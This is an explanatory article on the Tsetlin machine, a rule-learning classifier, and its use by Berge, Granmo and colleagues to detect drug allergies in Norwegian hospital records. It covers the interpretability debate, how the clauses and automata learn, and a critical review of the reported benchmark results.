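# The Tsetlin machine for readable medical text classification: the work of Berge, Granmo and colleagues

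## Allergies in patient records and the case for readable rules

Before an operation, hospital staff need to know whether the patient is allergic to any drug they plan to give. The answer is often in the patient's electronic health record, but in notes that nobody has time to read in full. The Tsetlin machine is a machine learning method that could help with the search. It learns if-then rules from examples and decides by adding up the rules' votes. Ole-Christoffer Granmo, a computer scientist at the University of Agder in Norway, introduced it in 2018. In *Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization*, Berge, Granmo and colleagues (2019) applied it to texts that included patient records from a Norwegian hospital. They wanted a program that could identify patients with allergies using rules that a doctor or nurse can read.

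Berge, Granmo and Tveit had already called undisclosed allergic reactions a major risk in surgery in their 2017 conference paper, *Combining Unsupervised, Supervised, and Rule-based Algorithms for Text Mining*. Allergies are hard to find in patient records largely because of the records' length and format. According to a summary of Berge's doctoral thesis, *Use of artificial intelligence to search the clinical narrative for information* (University of Agder, 2020), free text may make up 80 to 90% of the information in a record, and records often run to hundreds or even thousands of pages.

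Clinicians write notes in jargon and abbreviations, mix Latin and English into their own language, and misspell words. Berge, Granmo and colleagues (2023), in *Combining unsupervised, supervised and rule-based learning*, searched 863,937 clinical notes for words within four letter changes of "Penicillin" and found 33 misspelled variants. Those notes were only about 2% of the hospital's text, so the full archive probably holds more. The researchers warned that missing a single variant could be fatal, depending on how the software is used. Even with correct spelling, allergies would be hard to identify, because a doctor may note a suspected reaction that later turns out to be nothing, in much the same words as a confirmed allergy.

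Geir Thore Berge, the first author, trained as a nurse and works on clinical IT systems at Sørlandet Hospital Trust. Tor Oddbjørn Tveit is an anaesthetist there. According to an undated news article from the University of Agder, Tveit first suggested allergies as the test, reasoning that a system able to learn such a complex field could probably transfer to other areas of illness. Granmo supplied the learning algorithms.

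Their 2017 project was a decision-support system, software that shows clinicians relevant information and leaves the decision to them. It built a vocabulary from large amounts of unlabelled notes, let people label material semi-automatically, and added rules. The system later became ICCS (Information System for Clinical Concept Searching), which the hospital tried out with its own staff. Without handcrafted rules, the team had found it very difficult to tell from a record whether a patient was allergic to drugs, and experts need time to write and maintain such rules. The Tsetlin machine could learn rules from labelled records, and the team could try it on the hospital records from the 2017 project.

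### Sorting texts and measuring the result

Text classification means assigning each text to a category. An email might be classified as spam or not spam, a film review as favourable or unfavourable, and a patient's record as Allergy or No Allergy. In the kind discussed here, people label a set of texts by hand, and a program learns from those examples how to label new ones.

Suppose a hospital has 100 records, and 20 of the patients have an allergy. A program flags 25 records, and 15 of those flags are right. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of real cases that it finds, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67%. Plain accuracy, the share of all records labeled correctly, is 85%, but a program that flagged nobody, and so missed every allergy, would still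 score 80%. A missed allergy can injure the patient, whereas a false alarm takes up some of a doctor's time, so a hospital might reasonably accept lower precision for higher recall.

A linear classifier, such as logistic regression or naive Bayes, gives each term a weight and adds up the weights of the terms in the text. "Penicillin" and "reaction" might each raise the total for the label Allergy, and "not" might lower it slightly, but each term has the same effect whatever else the record contains. Berge and colleagues saw this as a weakness because the meaning of a clinical note often depends on which terms occur together.

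A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions, and each path from the first question to an answer is an if-then rule. Doctors have long used such trees to sort patients into groups. In *MediBoost*, Valdes, Luna and colleagues (2016) tried to build more accurate trees. They reported that methods combining many classifiers consistently beat standard trees.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights. There may be millions of them, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a clinician would recognise. Berge, Granmo and colleagues acknowledged in their Tsetlin machine paper that by 2019 such networks had greatly improved the accuracy of text classification, but objected that they had done so by sacrificing interpretability.

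### The argument for transparency

The case for readable rules starts from the duty of doctors and nurses to justify their decisions. Following earlier writers, Berge and colleagues hold that an algorithm that informs those decisions should also be able to explain its results. As stated, the argument is somewhat incomplete, because nobody expects a thermometer to explain its readings. Tveit compared the hospital's allergy system to an X-ray or a blood test, which is useful only once a doctor has interpreted it.

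Valdes and colleagues give a more practical reason. Every model makes mistakes, so its output will eventually conflict with a doctor's judgment, and most experts will then override it. A doctor who can see the reasons for a prediction has some basis for deciding whether to follow it or their own judgment.

Berge and colleagues next argue that neural networks cannot readily show the grounds for their outputs. Even trained data scientists may struggle to explain an output, or may need a long analysis to do so. An explanation can be added afterwards, typically with a second, simpler model that imitates the first, but Berge and colleagues object that this adds a new layer of abstraction to an already complicated model. In the preprint, Berge, Granmo and colleagues (2018) stated that such additions cannot explain a network's reasoning in a way that is both exhaustive and compact, but in the published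 version they call this an open question.

A model made of readable rules would let clinicians see directly how it classifies a record. Berge, Granmo and colleagues use this standard example: IF "rash" AND "reaction" AND "penicillin" THEN Allergy. A nurse can see which words count as evidence and can disagree with the rule.

The argument for readable rules also supports models other than the Tsetlin machine. Valdes and colleagues had decision trees in mind when they wrote that the medical community considers a classifier interpretable when if-then rules can explain its output. Short linear models arguably qualify too, since physicians have developed hundreds of scoring systems that give a patient points for each risk factor. The Tsetlin machine has to be more accurate or easier to read than these models to justify using it in a hospital.

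Granmo has since made the case more broadly. In an interview, Science Norway's *Can a Norwegian invention revolutionise artificial intelligence?*, he called today's systems "incomprehensible because they have become so complex", since the route to an answer is spread over thousands of tiny pieces. In the abstract of a talk, *The Tsetlin Machine*, he wrote of "logically interpretable learning", in which both the model and the way it learns are easy to follow. The publicity for his free textbook on the method includes a call to avoid "Big Tech's black box models". In October 2025, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) described Tsetlin machines as inherently more interpretable than methods built on neural networks in *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*. Granmo invented the method and also has a commercial tie to it, as chair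 of the technical steering committee of a company in the field, according to Literal Labs' *Professor Ole-Christoffer Granmo*.

In the same interview, Robert Jenssen, a professor of machine learning at UiT the Arctic University of Norway, disagrees. He argues that the problem can be solved without a new technology, because researchers can calculate which parts of the input a neural network prioritizes.

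### Rudin, London and the price of an explanation

The best-known case against adding explanations to black-box models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Yadav, Jiao and colleagues (2021), from Granmo's group, cite her in *Interpretability in Word Sense Disambiguation using Tsetlin Machine* when they write that the black-box nature of neural networks limits the networks' impact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that if an added explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Every added explanation is therefore wrong somewhere. If one agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it misleads in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are.

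Rudin also objects to explaining a network by calculating what it attends to, because the resulting maps show where the network is looking in an image but not what it does with what is there. In one of her examples, the map of evidence for a Siberian husky in a picture looks essentially the same as the map for a flute. Such an explanation also gives engineers a second model to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

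Rudin gives a medical example in which researchers found that their neural network was picking up on the word "portable" printed in X-ray images, which describes the X-ray machine rather than the patient. She argues that such an error would be hard to overlook in a readable model.

Alex John London, a philosopher who writes on medical ethics, rejected the premise in 2019, arguing that medicine relies heavily on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and why lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, until trials showed this to be false. *"Just" accuracy?*, an article that disagrees with London, quotes his central claim that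 decisions that are "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". On his view, patients need tested accuracy. If a readable model misses cases that an opaque one would catch, patients are harmed, and London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

The lithium comparison fits the allergy task poorly. Rudin separates understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, and London's examples mostly concern the second. A rule containing "rash" and "penicillin" shows what the program looked for; it isn't meant to explain why penicillin causes rashes.

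London's second argument applies more directly to the Tsetlin machine. If "interpretable" means that a person can step through every calculation, then a sufficiently complex rule-based system is not interpretable, and neither are most human decisions. Rudin would accept part of this. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once, and she complains that careless methods produce 200 conditions where five would do, although she allows that a large model can still give a small explanation for each case. A person can read each rule on its own but may not be able to understand hundreds of them together.

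The two differ over how to remedy hidden errors. London discusses a neural network that predicted asthmatics were less likely than other people to die of pneumonia. It had learned from asthmatics whom hospitals had sent straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. The researchers chose a less accurate model whose weights they could see and correct. London replies that the network's prediction was right, given the care asthmatics receive, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. He would use each system only for the specific decision on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and would compare it with standard practice in trials before deployment. These checks would catch many failures, but only those that somebody thought to test for.

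Rudin and London disagree less than they appear to. Rudin's proposed legal rule would bar a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. London objects to giving up accuracy, so his objection mostly doesn't apply where none is lost. Rudin thinks interpretability rarely requires that sacrifice. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, from data that included free-text repair tickets, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and interpreting the results led to larger gains because it exposed faults in the data. But she makes the claim most firmly for structured data with meaningful features, and hospital notes don't fit that description well. Whether it holds for allergies has to be tested. Rules are also not the only interpretable option. In SPIE's *Beyond the black box* (2024), Rudin explained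 that her laboratory was building interpretable neural networks for brain and heart signals.

Later writers have mostly asked which uses need an explanation. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, on decisions to withdraw treatment, notes that a lack of transparency is already a key cause of disputes with families, but leaves open the possibility that better accuracy could make up for an opaque system. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) replies to London that a physician who cannot explain a decision to the patient gives less effective and less respectful care, even if the machine is reliable. Chan would allow black boxes for patients in desperate situations, or for use like a spellchecker, when the physician can confirm the output independently. Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical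 Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but a much weaker one against all unexplainable medical AI.

When an allergy search flags a note, a doctor can check the result by reading the note, much as a writer can check a spellchecker's suggestion. A search that finds nothing is harder to confirm, because the only independent check is to read the whole record, about 200 documents for an average patient by Berge's count. Readable rules could matter most in that case, since a nurse or pharmacist could read them in advance and notice that a drug, or one of its 33 misspellings, is missing.

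## How the Tsetlin machine learns rules from labelled text

Before a Tsetlin machine can process a patient's record, another program has to turn the text into a list of bits. Berge and colleagues put the text in lower case, removed uninformative punctuation, and treated any string of characters between spaces as a term. Terms could also be short phrases. They ranked the terms by how much information each one gives about the label and kept the top 38,876 for the hospital records. A patient's record, with all its notes combined, then becomes a list of 38,876 bits, one for each term. A bit is 1 if its term occurs anywhere in the record and 0 if it doesn't.

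The list does not show how often or where a term occurs. Voltaren is a painkiller and Apocillin is a brand of penicillin. If every term is a single word, "reacts to Voltaren, not Apocillin" and "reacts to Apocillin, not Voltaren" produce identical lists, although a doctor would draw opposite conclusions from the two phrases. Each spelling also counts as a separate term, so a rule about "penicillin" does not match a record that contains only a misspelling. Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* that the method also struggles to connect related words unless the training texts link them.

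### Clauses and votes

A literal is a statement that a given term is present in the text or absent from it. The hospital vocabulary therefore gives 77,752 literals, two for each term. A clause joins some of these literals with AND, and it fires when all of them are true of a record. The clause "rash" AND "reaction" AND "penicillin" fires on any record that contains all three words, even if they were written years apart. A clause can also require absences, as in "reaction" AND NOT "pollen".

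Each clause has a fixed polarity. Half of the clauses are positive and vote for the category, here Allergy, and the other half are negative and vote against it. The vote sum is

v = (positive clauses that fire) − (negative clauses that fire)

and the record gets the label Allergy if v is greater than zero. Suppose that the "rash" clause fires along with six other positive clauses and four negative ones. Then v = 7 − 4 = 3, and the label is Allergy. If only three positive clauses had fired, v would be −1 and the label No Allergy, even though three rules had found signs of an allergy.

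Ties also go to No Allergy. Granmo originally assigned the category when v was zero or more, but Berge and colleagues require a majority. A record in which no clause fires therefore gets the same label as one with strong evidence against an allergy.

A linear classifier also adds up evidence, but term by term. It cannot represent a category that applies when exactly one of two terms is present, because no pair of fixed weights gives the right total for all four combinations of presence and absence. *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size*, by Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues, shows that a Tsetlin machine can represent this category with four clauses. Two positive clauses each require one term to be present and the other absent, and two negative clauses cover the cases where both are present or both are absent.

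The formula Berge and colleagues print is an OR of ANDs, which is disjunctive normal form, but they mistakenly call it "conjunctive normal form". Conjunctive normal form is an AND of ORs, such as ("rash" OR "itching") AND ("penicillin" OR "Apocillin"). Granmo explicitly chose the disjunctive form in 2018, although one sentence in his paper contains the same error. Abeyrathna and colleagues use the correct name.

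The finished classifier uses a vote count instead of the OR, a change Granmo made to make the method more robust to noisy data. A single firing clause is therefore one piece of evidence among possibly hundreds, rather than a complete reason for the label as it would be under an OR, so a reader also has to know which other clauses fired.

### One small learner for every literal

Finding good clauses by trying them all is infeasible. Granmo notes that k terms allow 2^(2^k) distinct logical formulas, which is 16 for two terms, 65,536 for four, and too many for any computer to try for a few dozen. The Tsetlin machine instead splits the problem into a very large number of yes-or-no choices, each about whether to include a particular literal in a particular clause.

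A Tsetlin automaton makes each choice to include or exclude a literal. M. L. Tsetlin devised this simple learner in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s to find out which action does better when an action sometimes brings a reward and sometimes a penalty. Its only memory is its state, a whole number from 1 to 2N. The automaton excludes its literal in states 1 to N and includes it in states N + 1 to 2N.

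A reward moves the state one step away from the middle, which makes the current choice harder to reverse. A penalty moves it one step towards the middle, or across it from N or N + 1, which reverses the choice. Granmo added a third response, inaction, which leaves the state unchanged. With N = 100, an automaton in state 100 needs one penalty to include its literal in the clause, while one in state 1 needs a hundred. A single odd record can therefore reverse an automaton's choice only if its state is next to the middle.

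With 38,876 terms, two literals per term and 500 clauses, the hospital system had 2 × 38,876 × 500 automata, or about 38.9 million.

### Type I and Type II feedback

The machine trains on one labelled record at a time. The clauses vote on it, and some of them then receive feedback. If the record's label is Allergy, positive clauses receive Type I feedback, which makes them match such records more closely. If the label is No Allergy, positive clauses receive Type II feedback, which stops them from firing on such records. Negative clauses receive the opposite type in each case.

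The table gives the probability that an automaton receives a reward or a penalty. The remaining probability is that of inaction, where the automaton receives neither. The specificity s is a number greater than 1 that the user chooses.

| Clause | Literal | Automaton's choice | Type I feedback | Type II feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | True | Include | Reward, (s − 1)/s | Inaction |
| Fires | True | Exclude | Penalty, (s − 1)/s | Inaction |
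| Fires | False | Exclude | Reward, 1/s | Penalty, 1 |
| Does not fire | True or false | Include | Penalty, 1/s | Inaction |
| Does not fire | True or false | Exclude | Reward, 1/s | Inaction |

One combination is missing because a clause that includes a false literal cannot fire.

Under Type I feedback, if the clause fires and the literal is true, the automaton moves one step towards inclusion with probability (s − 1)/s. In every other case it moves one step towards exclusion with probability 1/s. Berge and colleagues point out that the steps towards inclusion alone would make a clause memorise the record, by including every literal that is true of it. The steps towards exclusion prevent this by removing literals that other Allergy records do not share.

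The balance between the two can be worked out. Let q be the share of Allergy records in which the clause's other literals and the literal in question are all true. The average movement per Type I update is then

q × (s − 1)/s − (1 − q) × 1/s = q − 1/s

so the literal tends to enter the clause, and stay there, only if q is above 1/s. Granmo's own analysis of the method arrives at the same threshold.

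At s = 3, upward steps have a probability of 2/3 and downward steps 1/3, and a combination of terms is kept only if it occurs in more than a third of the category's texts. At s = 50, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, and 2% of the texts is enough. Low values therefore give short, general rules, while high values allow clauses with more literals, each describing a small group of texts. Berge and colleagues used s = 3 for the hospital records and s = 50 for newsgroup posts.

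High values of s that keep rare, informative terms also keep rare, useless ones. Granmo (2022) shows this with an example in a chapter of the textbook *An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines*. He considers a single automaton with four states, in a version of the method where the upward step always happens. Its literal is true in 10% of the texts inside the category and 10% of those outside it, so it doesn't help tell them apart. In the long run, the automaton includes the literal 4% of the time at s = 1 and 87% of the time at s = 15. Putting s = 3 and s = 50 into his formula gives about 26% and 99%.

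Type II feedback is simpler and acts only on clauses that fire for a record without the label. It moves every excluded false literal one step towards inclusion with probability 1. Once one of those literals enters the clause, the clause is false for that record. Type II never removes a literal, but if it adds a condition that real allergy cases don't meet, the clause stops firing on them and Type I's downward steps gradually remove the condition.

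Those downward steps also get training started. In Granmo's original procedure, each automaton begins at random in state N or N + 1, so a new clause includes about half of all the literals. If the vocabulary is large, the clause will almost certainly require some term to be both present and absent, so it cannot fire. Type I feedback then removes literals until the clause matches a record. A clause that loses all its literals counts as true during training, so that it can gain literals again. After training it counts as false, because otherwise it would vote on every record.

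### The vote target

Without the vote target T, most clauses might learn the same few common patterns, leaving none to recognise a patient whose only allergy is to grass. T prevents this by making feedback rarer as the vote for the right answer grows. Each clause receives feedback with probability (T − v)/2T for a record labelled Allergy and (T + v)/2T for one labelled No Allergy. If v falls outside the range from −T to T, the nearer limit is used instead. For positive clauses, the first formula gives the probability of Type I feedback and the second that of Type II. *torchtsetlin*, a software library for the method, keeps both formulas (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026).

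With T = 25, the value used for the hospital records, and a vote sum v of 5, each clause receives feedback with probability (25 − 5)/50 = 0.4 if the patient does have an allergy, so about 200 of the 500 clauses receive it. If the patient has no allergy, the prediction is wrong and the probability rises to (25 + 5)/50 = 0.6, or about 300 clauses. When v reaches 25, a record labelled Allergy produces no feedback, because enough clauses already recognise it.

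The machine therefore keeps learning from a correctly classified record until the vote margin reaches T. The algorithm published by Berge and colleagues applies Type II feedback to any record without the label, although they write that it follows a false alarm. For example, with T = 25 and v = −5, the system has correctly answered No Allergy, but each clause still has a 0.4 chance of an update.

Granmo also intended the vote target to limit noise. Each automaton behaves partly at random, and in a large team the combined noise can obscure the signal from the data, a problem that had confined earlier systems of this kind to small tasks. When the clauses already handle a record, the machine withholds feedback on it, which leaves the automata undisturbed.

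### Three records, two clauses

Berge and colleagues illustrate the process using two positive clauses and short extracts from three documents, with N = 100. At the start, the first clause contains only "reacts", whose automaton is close to state 200. The automaton for "to" is in state 1, so the word is firmly excluded, and the one for "Voltaren" is in state 100, on the boundary.

A document labelled Allergy contains "reacts to Voltaren". The clause fires, and its automata receive Type I feedback. "Voltaren" is true of the text but excluded from the clause, so at s = 3 its automaton has a 2/3 probability of receiving a penalty. The penalty moves it to state 101, and the clause becomes "reacts" AND "Voltaren". The automaton for "to" is just as likely to receive a penalty, but it is in state 1, so one step leaves it far from inclusion. Common words unrelated to allergies can stay excluded in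 this way if feedback from other records keeps moving their automata back to lower states.

Another Allergy document mentions "reacts" and "Apocillin" but not "Voltaren", so the first clause does not fire. A second clause, which still contains only "reacts", does fire. Its automaton for "Apocillin" moves from 100 to 101, and the clause becomes "reacts" AND "Apocillin". The two clauses, which started out alike, now cover different drugs. The same document could also make the first clause lose "Voltaren", a possibility Berge and colleagues leave out. If that clause is selected for feedback, its automaton for "Voltaren", still on the boundary at 101, has a one-in-three chance of moving back to 100, which would remove the word. A clause therefore needs repeated examples to fix a literal in place.

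The last document describes a patient without the allergy and contains the words "reacts", "Voltaren" and "not". The first clause wrongly fires on it and receives Type II feedback. The literal NOT "not", which is true when the word "not" is absent, is false for this document, and its automaton is on the boundary between exclude and include. One penalty adds the literal to the clause, which becomes "reacts" AND "Voltaren" AND NOT "not" and no longer fires on this document.

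The example follows only a few words. In the full system, the same update pushes up the automaton of every other excluded false literal, including one for each of the thousands of vocabulary terms missing from the document. Any of these literals whose automaton was in state 100 would enter the clause at the same time, whether or not it was related to allergies. Training on later Allergy records would have to remove the irrelevant ones. The new condition on "not" is also more plausible for a short extract than for a patient's whole record.

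### Whether the rules settle

In his 2018 paper, Granmo argues that the process leads to the best possible formula. He treats the automata as players in a game and shows that the right clauses form a Nash equilibrium, in which no single automaton would do better by switching its choice. He assumes that every pattern worth learning is more common than 1/s and that fewer than half of the labels are wrong. He only sketches a proof that the automata will reach such an equilibrium.

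His textbook makes a more modest claim, that training leads to a probability distribution over solutions rather than a single one, and that the machine keeps moving among them for as long as it learns. The rules a nurse reads are therefore the ones the machine held when training stopped. Another run on the same records, or one more pass through them, could produce somewhat different clauses. Using automata with more states makes this less of a problem, because a literal with good support then settles far from the boundary.

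### What the design costs

The user has to set s, T, N and the number of clauses before training, and the results are sensitive to these values. Berge and colleagues searched for good combinations by hand, because the automatic tools for neural networks did not yet support the Tsetlin machine. They judged the effort similar to configuring a neural network manually, but conceded that tuning could take longer in practice.

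None of these settings directly limits the length of a clause. Abeyrathna and colleagues found that standard training produced clauses with an average of 27 literals on film reviews and 44 on BBC sports articles. This is probably partly because most terms are missing from most texts. A literal such as NOT "pollen" is true nearly everywhere, so adding it hardly reduces how many texts a clause matches, and the downward steps are unlikely to remove it. Abeyrathna and colleagues therefore cap the length of clauses. When a clause exceeds the cap, Type I feedback can only push literals out.

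Memory use grows with the number of terms multiplied by the number of clauses. The 38.9 million automata for the hospital records need about 39 megabytes, because one byte can hold a state between 1 and 200. After training, each automaton needs only one bit, to record include or exclude. The newsgroup posts needed far more memory, with 15,000 terms and 15,000 clauses, or 450 million automata. If each of the 20 newsgroups had its own set of clauses, as is usual, the total was 9 billion. Berge and colleagues wrote that going much beyond 15,000 terms would require more memory, or a version of the method that exploits how few terms each text contains.

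Memory requirements also limit how much word order the system can recover. Adding the phrase "not Voltaren" to the vocabulary would let the system distinguish the two sentences about Voltaren and Apocillin, and would require 1,000 more automata in a system with 500 clauses. That is a small addition for one phrase, but a hospital's notes contain far more distinct phrases than distinct words, and each drug would need its own phrase in every spelling the staff use.

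## Accuracy on news posts, film reviews and patient records

Berge and colleagues tested the Tsetlin machine on newsgroup messages, film reviews and hospital records. Their method ignores word order and treats each misspelling as a new word, but could still classify most texts correctly. They ran the whole set of tests twice, once for the preprint of September 2018 and again for the version published in August 2019. Both rounds used the same three sources, but the samples and settings differed, and some results changed a great deal. They call the outcome "quite conclusive" in both versions.

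### Newsgroup posts

The 20 Newsgroups collection holds about 20,000 messages, spread almost evenly over 20 discussion groups. The task is to tell which group a message came from. For the preprint, Berge and colleagues merged groups into four broad classes (computers, recreation, science and politics) with 16,000 messages. They used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. With 8,006 terms and 1,600 clauses, the Tsetlin machine reached an F-measure of 99.8%. On nearly the same data, other researchers' neural networks had reached accuracies of 94.8 to 95.5%.

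That lead is less impressive beside the other scores. A support vector machine, here a linear classifier that puts the widest possible margin between categories, scored 99.7%, logistic regression 99.4% and a single decision tree 99.2%. The decision tree beat specialised networks by almost four points, so the task had probably become easier, most likely because of the choice of data. In the published version, Berge and colleagues note that a later release of the collection, called "bydate", leaves out duplicate messages and the headers that identify the newsgroup. They used the original release for the preprint and do not mention removing the headers, which may often have given the classifiers the correct answer.

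For the published version, Berge and colleagues switched to the bydate release and kept all 20 groups, training on 11,314 messages and testing on 7,532 later ones. The Tsetlin machine's accuracy averaged 81.5% over 100 runs, where guessing would give about 5%. Their support vector machine scored 82.2%, which means it classified about 50 more messages correctly. It and logistic regression also had higher recall than the Tsetlin machine and almost equal precision, and Berge and colleagues conclude that the three perform about the same. They were careful to report the Tsetlin machine's accuracy after the last of 200 passes through the training data, rather than the highest accuracy at any point in any run, which was 82.7%.

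Other researchers had already done better, reaching 86.1% with a neural network and 85.4% with a method that learns numerical representations of topics. Berge and colleagues point out that the highest-scoring systems used more terms, 53,160 in the best case, and that the Tsetlin machine's own accuracy rose with more terms. The number of terms may well explain the gap, but limited memory kept them from testing this, and a run of 200 passes already took about 13 hours on a server with 16 graphics processors.

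### Film reviews

The IMDb collection has 50,000 labelled film reviews, half of them favourable. Berge and colleagues trained on half of the reviews and tested on the rest. The Tsetlin machine averaged 89.2% accuracy over 100 runs, the highest of the methods they ran. They used 5,000 terms and 10,000 clauses in the preprint, and 7,500 terms and 20,000 clauses in the published version. Both versions report the same average and the same best single result (89.7%), so the extra terms and clauses do not seem to have improved accuracy.

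In the preprint, the Tsetlin machine narrowly beat the support vector machine, with an F-measure of 89.1% against 88.5%, although the support vector machine found slightly more of the real cases (recall of 89.1% against 88.2%). Four neural networks that read the words in order scored between 85.5 and 88.1%, and a decision tree scored 69.7%. The gap of almost 20 points between the two rule-based methods is probably the most useful result in either version for the argument about readable rules, because the decision tree is the model that doctors already know how to read.

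Berge and colleagues also cite better results from methods they did not run themselves. Wang and Manning reached 91.22% in 2012 with a fairly simple model, a support vector machine fed by naive Bayes statistics. Neural networks later reached 94.09% and then 95.68%. A system with 95.68% accuracy misjudges about 43 reviews in every 1,000, compared with 108 at 89.2%. The 95.68% network had learned word representations in advance from other text, and its developers gave these much of the credit. The Tsetlin machine did not use such representations, but Berge and colleagues planned to add them.

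### Allergies in 431 patient records

The test on patient records was the smallest and the closest to the intended use. Health professionals annotated about 20,000 notes on patients admitted to Sørlandet Hospital for orthopaedic surgery in 2014 and 2015 and labelled each patient Allergy or No Allergy. Berge and colleagues then randomly reduced the sample to 431 patients so that the two labels were roughly balanced. Those patients' records contain 76,319 documents and about 16 million words, or about 37,000 words per patient. The scores come from ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times.

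The preprint gives these results, in per cent, for six of the nine methods:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 65.0 | 76.2 | 69.9 ± 6.6 |
| Logistic regression | 73.4 | 66.9 | 69.6 ± 7.2 |
| Tsetlin machine | 70.3 | 70.2 | 69.3 ± 8.1 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a neural network) | 70.3 | 67.1 | 67.2 ± 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 69.3 | 59.7 | 63.7 ± 8.0 |
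| Decision tree | 59.7 | 57.3 | 57.9 ± 8.7 |

The Tsetlin machine came third, just behind two linear classifiers. It beat the decision tree by 11 points, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Naive Bayes found six more allergies in every 100 than the Tsetlin machine did, but it also raised more false alarms. If that difference is real, a hospital most worried about missed allergies might have preferred naive Bayes.

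The order changed in the published version. The Tsetlin machine came first by a small margin, followed by naive Bayes and then logistic regression, but Berge and colleagues call the differences among the three statistically insignificant.

Each test fold holds about 43 patients, so a single patient changes its accuracy by 2.3 points. *Classification results*, an online compilation of benchmark scores, warns that most classifiers' results can differ by several per cent when the data is divided slightly differently. In the preprint, Berge and colleagues describe the ± figures as 95% confidence intervals in one place and as standard deviations in another. They are probably standard deviations, because the accuracy of a program that is right 70% of the time would vary by about 7 points between groups of 43 patients through chance alone, which is close to the spread in the table.

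Repeating the cross-validation ten times reduces the effect of chance in how the records are split, but every repeat uses the same 431 patients. A score of 70% on 431 cases has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and only 0.6 points separated first place from third in the preprint.

### How the team chose the settings

Most of the Tsetlin machine's settings for the allergy test stayed the same between the two versions, but the number of training passes per fold fell from 100 to 2, and Berge and colleagues give no reason. Stopping early can be sensible, because each fold trains on about 388 patients but uses 38,876 terms, about 100 times as many, and a flexible method will soon begin to fit chance patterns in those records. But if researchers choose when to stop by looking at the test scores, the reported score will be too high.

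For the neural networks, Berge and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data to make this decision. They do not describe doing the same for the Tsetlin machine, whose settings they searched by hand. They also tried several ways of dividing the patients into training and test sets, and settled on 90/10 because it "delivered the best overall results". They do not say whether they chose the terms afresh for each fold. If they ranked the terms once, using all 431 patients, then the test patients' labels influenced the choice of vocabulary, although this would probably have raised the other methods' scores too. The combined effect may be small, but the Tsetlin machine's lead was small enough that it could still matter.

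In a much longer run of 2,000 passes, accuracy peaked at 79.1% in pass 294 and later settled at 68 to 69%, which gives some idea of how far a lucky result can stray from the average. Berge and colleagues suggest that the peak reflects "temporary overfitting on the test set". The model isn't trained on the test patients, so they presumably mean that one of 2,000 slightly different sets of clauses happened to suit those patients. The peak may come from a single fold, since 34 right answers out of 43 make 79.1%. If so, the model classified only four or five more patients correctly than usual.

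The balanced sample also makes it hard to tell how the program would do on a ward. Suppose that half of the 431 patients had an allergy. With precision and recall both at 70%, the program must then have wrongly flagged about 30% of the patients without one. At the same rates, among 100 patients of whom 20 have an allergy, it would find 14 of the 20 and raise 24 false alarms, which is a precision of 37%.

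### The claim of best average scores

In both versions, Berge and colleagues say that the Tsetlin machine had the best average recall and precision across the three datasets. The recall claim is wrong for the preprint, whose tables give an average of 86.8% for naive Bayes and 86.1% for the Tsetlin machine. The precision claim holds narrowly, at 86.7% against 86.4% for logistic regression. They could also have claimed the best average F-measure, at 86.1% against 85.4% for logistic regression. However, an average over three such different tasks means little, since the preprint's near-perfect newsgroup scores count as much as the allergy results.

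Berge and colleagues answer some of these objections in advance. They write that they tuned every method with equal effort, that better settings may exist for any of them, and that results on so few patients are bound to fluctuate. They think naive Bayes and logistic regression did well on the allergy data because simple models cannot fit the training records too closely. This explanation is plausible with 100 terms per patient.

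They also point out that linear methods did well on all three datasets, so the experiments may not have shown what the Tsetlin machine can do with patterns that a linear method cannot represent. They recommend testing it on such data. This is a fair point, but in making the case for the method they had described patient records as texts in which single words mislead and the meaning depends on context. Rules that combine terms should therefore have helped in the allergy test. Either the combinations matter less than they expected, or 388 patients are too few to learn them from, but the experiment does not show which.

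### Results since 2019

The plain method now does slightly better, with Gao and colleagues listing it at 90.62% on the IMDb reviews. The larger gains come from language models, which have learned word associations from huge amounts of text. Two papers from 2026 use such a model to add related words to each text before a Tsetlin machine classifies it.

In the first, from April, Gao and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to split each label into possible reasons, such as a positive review "due to plot", and to write 200 short examples of each. They trained a simplified Tsetlin machine, one that cannot use the absence of a word as evidence, on these invented texts. The words it included most firmly became keywords for that reason. The program then added the keywords to real texts that seemed to match. One review reads "A crazy ride with a twisted ending". The plain method dropped "crazy" and "twisted"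 as too rare and misclassified the review, but classified it correctly when "plot", "twist" and "engaging" were added.

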